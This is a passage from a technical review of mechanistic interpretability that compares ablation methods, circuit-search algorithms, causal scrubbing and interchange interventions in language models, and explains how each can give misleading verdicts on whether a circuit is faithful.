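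A pathway was hard to detect when it spread its signal over 128 neurons and kept each one within its normal range, so that only the combination was unusual. In the three larger models, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. A version of the test that compares combinations of neurons did better in some cases, reaching 0.85, but was near chance on the pronoun task in two of the four models. This kind of pathway is a larger version of the toy path patch, and no existing test detects it reliably.

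DAS was especially likely to use the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways drove neurons out of range, they supplied more than half of the model's preference in 81–100% of DAS's successes. That share was below 8% for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the model's own signal was strong, but it was higher in the larger models. Gradient descent can settle on any direction that produces the right output, so it will find a hidden pathway if that is easier. In GPT-2 small, penalising unusual downstream activity reduced the share on the pronoun task from nearly all to under 5%. But when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the model's main directions and such pathways were present, at least 92% of its remaining successes still came from the pathways, even with the penalty.

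To estimate how often natural models have hidden pathways, Liu and Chen ran the downstream test on the same models without planting any. At most 0.8% of successes from ordinary patching, mean-difference patching or DAS appeared to depend on out-of-range neurons. In the larger of two Pythia models, DAS still changed 24–33% of answers when it was barred from the most prominent direction in the activations, and none of its 2,232 successes failed the test. This suggests that the genuine signal extends over many directions, which supports Wu and colleagues. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of restricted DAS's successes on subject–verb agreement appeared to depend on out-of-range neurons. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because later layers may react to the test itself and exaggerate the dependence.

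The low rate for ordinary patching is evidence only against pathways the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same criterion detected 80–94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism and involved out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that kept every neuron in range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last word position, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention.

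Liu and Chen did not test zero or mean ablation, and Gupta and colleagues did not check whether an ablation activated a hidden pathway. A decisive experiment would combine the two designs, using networks with known circuits whose training did not favour any one ablation, including some with in-range hidden pathways. Researchers could apply zero, mean, optimal and resample ablation to the same components, compare each result with the known circuit, and switch off the hidden pathways to see which errors disappear. Those errors would be due to the unusual state, while any that remained would need another explanation, such as the loss of a constant that the network uses.

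## Does the choice of ablation change the circuit that is found?

Researchers usually ablate at two stages, first to search for a circuit and then to test it. Most experiments on how much the choice of ablation matters change only the test, by measuring a finished circuit again with a different replacement value. These experiments show how much a circuit's score can change, but not whether a search using the other ablation would have found a different circuit.

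### Circuits for common and rare words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for separate circuits for common and rare words in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt consisted of five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model had to predict the target. The words in each prompt came from one of four bands of frequency in the models' training data, or from a control mixture of all four.

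The search used ACDC, an algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. ACDC starts with the whole network and tests its connections one at a time, replacing the value each one carries with the value from a corrupted prompt. Here, the corrupted prompt had random words in place of the five repeated words. If the replacement barely changes the model's predictions, ACDC permanently removes the connection. Three runs per condition, each with fresh prompts, produced 75 circuits.

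Two circuits from the same band shared slightly more connections than two from different bands, so the choice of words did affect the search. To test whether this mattered, the researchers took the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one condition. If the added connections served mainly that condition's band, accuracy should have risen mainly on that band. In the largest model, it rose by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 on the others, so the added connections were almost as useful on the other bands.

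In this test, everything outside the circuit took its values from corrupted prompts, as it had during the search. A small advantage for the circuit's own band remained and was statistically significant in all five models. The researchers then repeated the test with mean and zero ablation. The table shows the advantage, which is the gain on the circuit's own band minus the average gain on the other bands, in percentage points.

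| Model | Resample | Mean | Zero | Gain on own band under zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 | −11.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 12.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1.6 | 6.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.8 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.3 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The advantage was not significant in any model under mean ablation. It nearly vanished under zero ablation, and in two models it was very slightly reversed. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage probably came from resampling rather than a real difference between the bands.

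The table supports this conclusion less well than the significance tests suggest. In the three largest models, the advantage was bigger under mean ablation than under resampling, so the lack of significance doesn't mean it disappeared. When the researchers added a band of very rare words, the advantage under mean ablation was positive in all three runs of every model.

We can learn little from zero ablation about the three largest models, because their circuits got fewer than 1 in 200 prompts right under it. The added connections raised their accuracy by less than half a point on any band, so an advantage of two points could not have appeared. In the smallest model, the added connections lowered accuracy. Only Pythia-160M allows a reasonable comparison, and the advantage did disappear in that model.

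On a second task, choosing between "is" and "are" to match a subject, Pythia-410M had a significant advantage of 1.9 points under resampling, 0.2 under zero ablation and about none under mean ablation. Yet when the researchers compared the ablations directly, no difference survived correction for multiple tests. The paper warns that a result that is significant under one ablation and not under another does not show that the two ablations disagree, a caution that also applies to the copying task.

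Their broader claim, that all the bands share one mechanism, doesn't depend on this small advantage. Even under resampling, the band-specific connections helped the other bands 81–97% as much as their own. The researchers also patched late-layer activations from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. The four larger models gave the source prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two bands matched. The method can also detect separate mechanisms where they exist. In small models trained to follow two different rules, connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

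### Keeping components or keeping connections

The same study found that testing a circuit by whole components rather than individual connections had a much larger effect than the choice of replacement values. ACDC selects connections, but researchers often test circuits by keeping whole components. In this looser test, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level, a component with at least one connection in the circuit keeps all its outgoing connections. An edge-level test keeps only the connections that the search selected.

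For example, let a = 0 in the toy network, with b = 4 in the clean input and −2 in the corrupted one. Suppose a search has found every connection except the one from h to g. In an edge-level test, g receives the corrupted value h = −2, so g = 0 and the output is 4. In a source-level test, h also passes its clean value to g, because h has another connection in the circuit. The output is then 7, as in the intact network, so the missing connection goes undetected.

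In Pythia-1.4B, the connections common to all five conditions scored 12% in the edge-level test and 97% in the source-level test. The complete circuits scored 88% in the edge-level test, so part of a circuit can score higher than the whole if the part is evaluated with the easier source-level test. The gap between the two tests was 22 points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

Zero ablation also looks much worse in the edge-level test than in the source-level test for the three largest models. Under zero ablation, their circuits kept 35–90% accuracy in the source-level test, but at most 0.5% in the edge-level test.

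### Where zero and mean ablation agree

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found much closer agreement between ablations. It covers six tasks, from addition to school science questions, in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers looked for circuits twice, once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units and once with individual neurons. For each prompt, they selected the 10% of units that seemed most important. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half of its prompts.

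To estimate importance, they used two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which approximate the effect of patching each unit without running every patch. They then tested the circuits in two ways:

- Necessity is the extra accuracy a model loses when its task circuit is ablated instead of a random set of the same size and type, as a share of its original accuracy.
- The specificity gap is the extra accuracy, in percentage points, that a task loses when its own circuit is ablated instead of another task's.

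| Units and search method | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The main finding holds under both zero and mean ablation. Ablating a task's component circuit hurts that task about as much as ablating another task's circuit, while neuron circuits are much more specific to their tasks. Some individual results changed more than these averages. For the RelP neuron circuits in two Llama models, switching from zero to mean ablation lowered necessity from 0.48 to 0.39 in one model and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other.

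The study's other main finding is about consistency, the share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. With EAP-IG, the median was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons. Switching the test from zero to mean ablation could not have changed these figures, because they depend only on which components or neurons the search had already put in each circuit.

Zero and mean ablation probably agree partly because the experiment removes only a small circuit and leaves the rest of the model alone. Bayat Makou and colleagues instead ablated everything outside the circuit, which was between 69% and 97% of the connections. With so many replacements at once, small differences between ablations can add up. The random control in the necessity score also contributes to the agreement, because it accounts for damage that an ablation would do almost anywhere.

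Changing the search method changed the circuit far more than switching from zero to mean ablation did. The component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, where 0 means no shared members and 1 means identical circuits. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, by 0.56 on average. Some of the disagreement between the methods may come from the direction of the patch. RelP estimates the effect of restoring clean values in a corrupted run, while EAP-IG averages over several points between the corrupted and clean prompts.

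### Published circuits under different tests

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed how much a circuit's score depends on how it is tested. The paper compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two made all the same choices. The studies differed in whether they replaced components or connections, which values they inserted, and whether they treated each word position separately.

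Miller and his co-authors then retested the Mary and John circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported a score of 87%. The original test mean-ablated whole attention heads and took account of the positions at which each head belonged to the circuit. Changing these choices had the following effects:

- Ablating connections instead of heads raised the score substantially. With separate word positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the correct name more strongly than the full model did.
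- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant for heads but not for connections.
- Ablating at every word position, instead of following the positions given in the circuit, consistently lowered the score.

Testing connections instead of whole components raised the score here but lowered it in the Pythia models. The two results are compatible because a test that keeps whole components also keeps connections the circuit doesn't include. Removing those connections lowers the score if they help the model, as in the Pythia models, and raises it if they work against the correct answer. The second case could explain the result for the Mary and John circuit, which contains heads that make the correct name less likely.

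The order of averaging and division also affected the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the preference for the correct name over all prompts, then calculated the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives substantially higher scores. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the first method gives 100%. The second method averages 75% and 200%, which gives 137.5%.

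Scores also varied widely between individual prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but fail to match it on many individual prompts.

The other two circuits gave similar results. For the docstring circuit, from a four-layer model, ablating connections with means gave much higher scores than ablating them with resampled values. Scores were low when the circuit was kept only at its specified word positions, which suggests that it also matters at other positions. The sports circuit never gave the right answer under resample ablation but did much better under mean ablation.

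Miller and colleagues suggest that the original researchers might have included different connections if they had used other tests. This is plausible, because researchers use test scores to decide when a circuit is complete. But nobody repeated the original searches with the other tests, and rescoring a finished circuit can't confirm what those searches would have found.

### What resampling leaves in place

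A compiled model gives more direct evidence that the choice of ablation can change the circuit itself. Tracr translates a short program into transformer weights, so researchers know in advance how the model works. One Tracr model, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

One connection in this model runs directly from the input to an attention head. The model uses it only for the position of each character. The third character is in third position in every input, so resampling the connection puts back the same positions and doesn't change the output. Zero ablation does change the output, because it erases the positions. A search based on resampling should therefore leave out this connection, while one based on zero ablation has to include it.

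When Conmy and colleagues compared three search algorithms, they counted the connection as part of the correct circuit. All three algorithms used resampling or an approximation of it, and none fully recovered that circuit. One of them, ACDC, already worked on connections. Miller and colleagues adapted the other two to do the same and graded all three against the circuit that resampling requires. All three then scored perfectly on X-Proportion and on a second compiled model, which reverses a list. They had seemed to fail because the circuit they were first graded against assumed a different ablation.

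The general principle is that resampling preserves whatever the base and source inputs have in common. Let v(x) be the value a connection carries on input x, and let u(v) be the part of that value that the rest of the network uses. If

```
u(v(s)) = u(v(x))
```

for a source s, then resampling from s has no effect, even if the network could not do the task without the connection. Zero ablation replaces u(v(x)) with u(0), which is usually different.

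According to Miller and colleagues, mean and resample ablation both preserve information that is constant across the prompts. But the two differ when each prompt has its own corrupted copy. (This follows from the definitions, not from their paper.) Resampling from the copy preserves everything the two prompts share, even if it varies from pair to pair, whereas mean ablation reliably preserves only what is constant across the whole reference set.

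In the toy network, for example, suppose a is 0 or 10, equally often. Let the base input be a = 10 and b = 4, and its corrupted copy be a = 10 and b = −2. The table shows the effect of ablating only the connection from a to the output.

| Ablation | Value of a that reaches the output | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 17 |
| Resample from the corrupted copy | 10 | 17 |
| Resample from any input | 0 or 10 | 7 or 17 |
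| Mean | 5 | 12 |
| Zero | 0 | 7 |

A search that resamples from corrupted copies will remove this connection because resampling it never has any effect. The other three ablations show that the output depends on the connection.

This may explain why the circuits for copying words did worse under mean ablation. Each clean prompt differs from its corrupted copy only in the last five words. Activations in a Pythia model depend only on the current and earlier positions, so they are the same in both prompts at every position before those five words, including that of the target word. Resampling a connection has no direct effect at those positions, so ACDC can remove a connection that helps to process the target word there, provided it isn't also needed later in the prompt. Mean ablation replaces the target's activations with an average over many words, so the removal then affects the output. Average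 circuit accuracy ranged from 42% to 96% across the five models under resampling and from 14% to 68% under mean ablation.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the near-total failure under zero ablation to activations far outside the usual range. The failure could also come from losing information that the two prompts share, and their experiment can't separate these two causes.

Searches that estimate the effect of a patch have the same blind spot. The basic formula behind EAP-IG, as given in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, is

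```
score of c = (a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · ∂L/∂a_c
```

where a_c is the activation of component c, x is the clean prompt, x′ is the corrupted prompt and L measures performance. If c has the same activation on both prompts, the difference is zero and so is the score, however much the model needs c. Using zero or mean ablation in the final test cannot bring back a component that the search has already left out.

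### Which circuit to report, and how to find out more

Causal abstraction explains why zero ablation and interchange interventions can disagree without either being wrong. In X-Proportion, setting the connection that carries positions to zero changes the output, so the output depends on that connection. But no interchange intervention on the connection has any effect, so the difference between the outputs on two inputs of the same length does not depend on it. The results differ because an interchange intervention holds fixed everything the two prompts share, while zero ablation holds none of it fixed.

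Which circuit to report depends on the question, as Gross and Miller agreed, and the theory doesn't determine it. A paper that reports a circuit therefore needs to describe the prompts and replacement values that produced it.

We also can't tell from the theory how often the choice matters in trained models. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark compares replacement values at the search stage, but it tests every circuit with counterfactual values, so we don't know whether circuits found with mean ablation would have scored best if tested with mean ablation. Li and Janson searched separately under each ablation, but the lowest losses under different ablations are not directly comparable.

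Researchers could settle the question by running the same search algorithm on the same model under zero, mean and resample ablation, then testing every circuit under all three. They would have to repeat each search several times, because searches are noisy. In Pythia-1.4B, two ACDC circuits from the same band had an average overlap of only 0.385, although each worked about as well on the other's prompts. Low overlap between circuits found under different ablations would therefore mean little unless it was clearly below the overlap between repeated runs with the same ablation. The circuits should also be of similar size, since moving ACDC's removal threshold by one step changed their size by a factor of two or three. The experiment would take a lot of compute but is feasible. The original 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, so three ablations would take roughly 2,200.

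The researchers could then examine any connections that appear only in the zero-ablation circuits. If these connections carry information that the clean and corrupted prompts share, they should have an effect under resampling when the source prompts vary that information. For the copying task, the source prompts would need a different target word. If the connections have no effect with any source prompt, zero ablation more likely put the network into an unusual state.

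## Does agreement under interchange interventions show that an explanation is right?

An explanation can be wrong even if, with the replacement values settled, it correctly predicts the network's output after every swap a researcher makes. How strongly this agreement supports the explanation depends on which swaps the researcher made and how much freedom they had in choosing what to swap.

### The same operation can give different verdicts

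Causal scrubbing and the interchange tests of Geiger and colleagues both insert activations from other inputs, but each accepts explanations that the other rejects. Two explanations of the toy network show this. Let a = 0, so the intact network outputs 2 when b = −2 and 7 when b = 4.

According to one explanation, h and g each store whether b is positive, and the output is 7 if both are "yes" and 2 otherwise. One interchange intervention refutes this. If b = 4 and we replace g with its value from b = −2, the explanation predicts 2, but the network outputs 4. Causal scrubbing never makes this swap, because it takes g only from inputs that agree with the base on whether b is positive. Here those inputs all have the same b, so nothing changes and the explanation gets a perfect score. In the extreme case, an explanation in which every component stores the entire input permits no swaps, so it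 passes for any network.

The other explanation, which doesn't mention g, is that h stores whether b is positive and the output is 7 or 2 accordingly. Every interchange intervention on h gives the predicted output, because the network recomputes g from the new h. Causal scrubbing takes g from random inputs, so half of the outputs are wrong. The results differ because, under scrubbing, leaving g out counts as a claim that g doesn't matter, while in the interchange test g still responds to h as usual. If a researcher redraws the network so that g is part of the step from h to the output, the explanation will pass scrubbing too.

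A less common test, locally consistent abstraction, checks one step of the computation at a time. The researcher looks for a translation τ from activations to high-level values such that, at every step,

```
τ(network's rule applied to the incoming activations)
    = explanation's rule applied to τ(incoming activations)
```

Suppose a network computes its answer in two identical circuits and averages the results. An explanation that mentions only one of them will often pass the local test, because each step it describes is correct. It will fail scrubbing and interchange tests, because the other circuit also affects the output. But those two tests compare only outputs, so an explanation with invented steps can pass them. If a network's output never changes, any explanation of the steps before it will pass both, though it may still fail the local test.

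Small errors also affect the three tests differently. An explanation of a network that simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, might be off by a rounding error at each step. It would be nearly perfect by the local test but completely wrong by the other two if the simulation ran long enough.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues proved in 2021 that perfect interchange intervention accuracy implies a valid causal abstraction, but only for a high-level model reduced to a single intermediate variable. With more variables, the outputs can match even when the intermediate values do not. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even an exact transformation does not show where the network represents each high-level variable.

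### Causes that the tests miss

Early interchange tests changed only one high-level variable at a time, so more false explanations passed. For example, suppose a network checks whether a number x is between 5 and 10. Five identical components each make the whole check, and the network outputs the majority result. A false explanation might say that two components check only that x is at least 5, two check only that it is at most 10, and one checks both, with the output "yes" if at least four checks pass. This explanation predicts the right output for every input and after every swap of one component's result, because changing one result never changes the majority.

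Patching two components at once refutes the explanation. If x = 7 and the first two components take their values from x = 1, only three checks pass, so the explanation predicts "no", but the network outputs "yes" because three out of five is a majority. Causal scrubbing also rejects the explanation. If x is 1, 7 or 18 with equal probability, then on x = 7 each of the four components with a supposed half-check is as likely to receive "no" as "yes", and the network gives the right answer only 11 times in 16.

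Changing one component may have no effect because the others are enough to produce the same output, as with the inputs of an OR gate. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that methods that change one component at a time will systematically miss such causes. Mueller distinguishes overdetermination from preemption, where one cause keeps another inactive, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Researchers can find backups by ablating other heads first, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* does, but with overdetermination it isn't obvious which component to ablate first.

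It isn't clear how often this happens. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components contribute to the same output, their effects usually add up, so each has its own measurable effect.

Patching can also miss an effect because effects do not always carry along a chain. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. Yet the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. The same can happen in a network. Suppose m is a copy of x, and the output is x − m. Changing x changes m, and changing m alone changes the output, but patching x has no effect because m changes with it and the output stays at 0. Path patching from x through m does change the output.

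A search that keeps only components whose patches change the final output will therefore drop x and leave m unexplained. Mueller found a case like this in Pythia-70M. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists included a feature that promotes the next number, but nothing in the circuit fed into that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. The new circuit ran from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. Including every such local effect would make circuits too large to read, so Mueller recommends keeping some of them and using varied data to filter out effects that matter on only a few inputs.

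Redundancy also means that a circuit may be able to support a behaviour even if the intact model does not depend on it. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore scores the effect of patching the circuit itself as well as that of patching everything else.

### Omitted components whose effects cancel

A circuit can also score well because the effects of the ablations outside it happen to cancel out. The risk is greater when an algorithm chooses what to ablate.

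Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has few connections. They then pruned the models using mean ablation to find small circuits for particular tasks. A 2026 post, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the main results in small two-layer models, mostly with zero ablation, and then tested whether the pruned circuits matched what the models did.

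One test in the post used an invented nonsense task. After a sentence opening such as "when leo went to the woods", the next word had to be "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed only about 10 nodes, so circuit size is somewhat informative. But the high score on the nonsense task came from the pruning, since there is no reason to expect the intact model to follow such a rule.

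Another test used sentences in which one person speaks to another, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The author pruned only on sentences whose two names had opposite genders, where "use the gender of the first name" and "use the opposite of the second name's gender" give the same answer. The intact model was also right on 81% of sentences with same-gender names, so it must have relied mainly on the first rule. The author ran the pruning 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that did well on the opposite-gender sentences. Many of these gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched, so they followed the second rule.

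A commenter on the post suggested that cancellation might explain results like these. In a large network, an algorithm can choose a set of important components whose removal leaves almost any desired output, because the effects of removing them cancel out. Suppose a circuit contributes 4 points to the model's preference for the right answer, and the researcher has left out one component that adds 3 points and another that subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the total at 4.

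| Omitted components ablated | Preference for the right answer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4 |
| Both | 4 |
| Only the one that adds 3 | 1 |
| Only the one that subtracts 3 | 7 |

The usual test ablates both omitted components and finds no change, so the circuit looks complete. The commenter proposes ablating random subsets of the omitted components instead, or letting an adversary choose the subset that does the most damage. Here the adversary would ablate only the helpful component, which would reduce the preference to 1.

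Ablating random subsets of the omitted components reveals the problem only with a suitable score. If each omitted component has a 50% chance of being ablated, the average preference in this example is still 4, but the average squared difference from the intact model is 4.5 instead of zero.

The adversary also needs limits, because it can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. The commenter's group makes it choose one subset for a whole batch of prompts, so it can't tailor the ablation to each prompt.

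Like cancellation, rescaling can give a circuit a misleadingly good score. The final layer of these models rescales its input to a standard size, so it can amplify a pruned circuit's weak signal towards the right answer. When the post's author fixed the scaling at its values in the intact model, circuits had to be much larger to do equally well. Fixing the scaling improved performance on the same-gender sentences in one model but worsened it in another. The author also later regretted using zero ablation, which had given smaller circuits than mean ablation but possibly less faithful ones.

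### When the researcher can also choose how to read the activations

Distributed alignment search uses an algorithm to choose what to swap, much as pruning uses one to choose what to ablate. It fits the directions to patch using an alignment map, normally a rotation, which converts a layer's activations into new coordinates before the swap and back afterwards.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They prove that a map with perfect agreement then exists for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, under these assumptions:

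- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network's layers can accommodate the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, each input has its own distinct activations, so the map can look up what the algorithm would output after each swap and convert the swapped coordinates into an activation that produces that output. The map therefore performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

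Their experiments suggest that the last assumption matters little in practice. One task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors match, meaning that the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With flexible maps, a small network with random weights reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy. The other was a version of the Mary and John task, where the algorithm's only intermediate variable is the order of the names. Flexible maps reached 100% on untrained Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which can't do the task.

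As the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, the scores for rotations followed its ability more closely, but they were sometimes higher than the model's own score. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks encode information, and that there is no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

Testing on new data provides some protection. The flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy was low in a further experiment where the test sentences used entirely new names. This suggests that the maps had learned something about particular names instead of a general variable for the names' order. The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that a map learned from limited data will work on other data.

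The result applies only indirectly to ordinary activation patching, which uses no learned map. If a researcher patches h in the toy network from an input with b = −2, the output with a = 0 is 2 whatever the explanation predicts. The explanation has no influence on the swap, so its prediction can turn out wrong. Researchers regain some freedom to make an explanation fit when they search through many components or explanations and report the best match, but far less than a flexible map gives them.

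One reply is to restrict the map. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the choice of permitted operations as part of what it means for a system to implement a computation. It also notes that researchers knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. On that evidence, allowing only linear maps is reasonable.

Linear maps can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, prove that an invertible linear map can join two unrelated directions in a layer if the activations are separated well enough. One direction distinguishes two kinds of input, and the other changes the output. The diagonal patch on p and q worked similarly, except that q was normally inactive, while the model may use both of these directions for other purposes. In Pythia-1B, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject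 appear to control whether the next verb was singular or plural, although gender does not determine verb number in English.

Their second example is an explanation that researchers had seriously proposed, that Llama 3.1 8B stores whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. If it does, swapping that variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations did not find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible map did. Yet addition hardly depended on the two dimensions that this map found. Ablating them lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after ablating random pairs of dimensions.

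Ablation exposed a problem here that the interchange interventions had missed. The evidence is not conclusive because, as *Parasite Features* acknowledges, other components may have compensated. It is still a good reason to ablate what an alignment search has found, even though the theory covers ablations less fully than swaps.

### What a successful test supports

Even with fixed components, a patching result covers only the prompts and replacement values that the researcher used. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give two reasons why conclusions from such experiments often fail elsewhere. The claim may require a stronger kind of evidence than the researcher has, as when they infer from a correlation that a component has an effect. Or the evidence may be of the right kind but fit several explanations that agree on the tested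 prompts and differ on others. For example, sentences with opposite-gender names can't distinguish the two pronoun rules, however many the researcher tests.

Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 papers. Readers could take about half of them to mean more than the method supports, such as when a paper calls the components found by patching "the circuit". This was a pilot study, and the figure depends on how the researchers interpreted verbs like "encodes", which some authors may use loosely.

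They add that calling a component necessary is a counterfactual claim about a specific input. A researcher can test such a claim about a named component by running the same prompt again with the component ablated. It remains uncertain whether other components could do the same job, and whether the result holds for untested prompts.

A defender of causal abstraction can accept all of this. The theory defines what an explanation predicts, and therefore which experiments would refute it. It does not imply that an explanation that survives those experiments is true. In the toy network, the explanation that h and g must both be "yes" fits every ordinary run, but a single swap of g refuted it. The output of 4 would have been hard to interpret without a definition of what the explanation predicts for that swap.

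This defence is strongest for claims that an explanation matches the network exactly. Real explanations rarely match every time, and there is no agreed score below which one fails, so researchers can keep a mediocre explanation and call it approximate. The defence also requires them to choose the permitted alignment maps before the test. If they can switch to a more flexible map whenever an explanation fails, then under the assumptions of Sutter and colleagues' theorem, no interchange experiment can refute that explanation.
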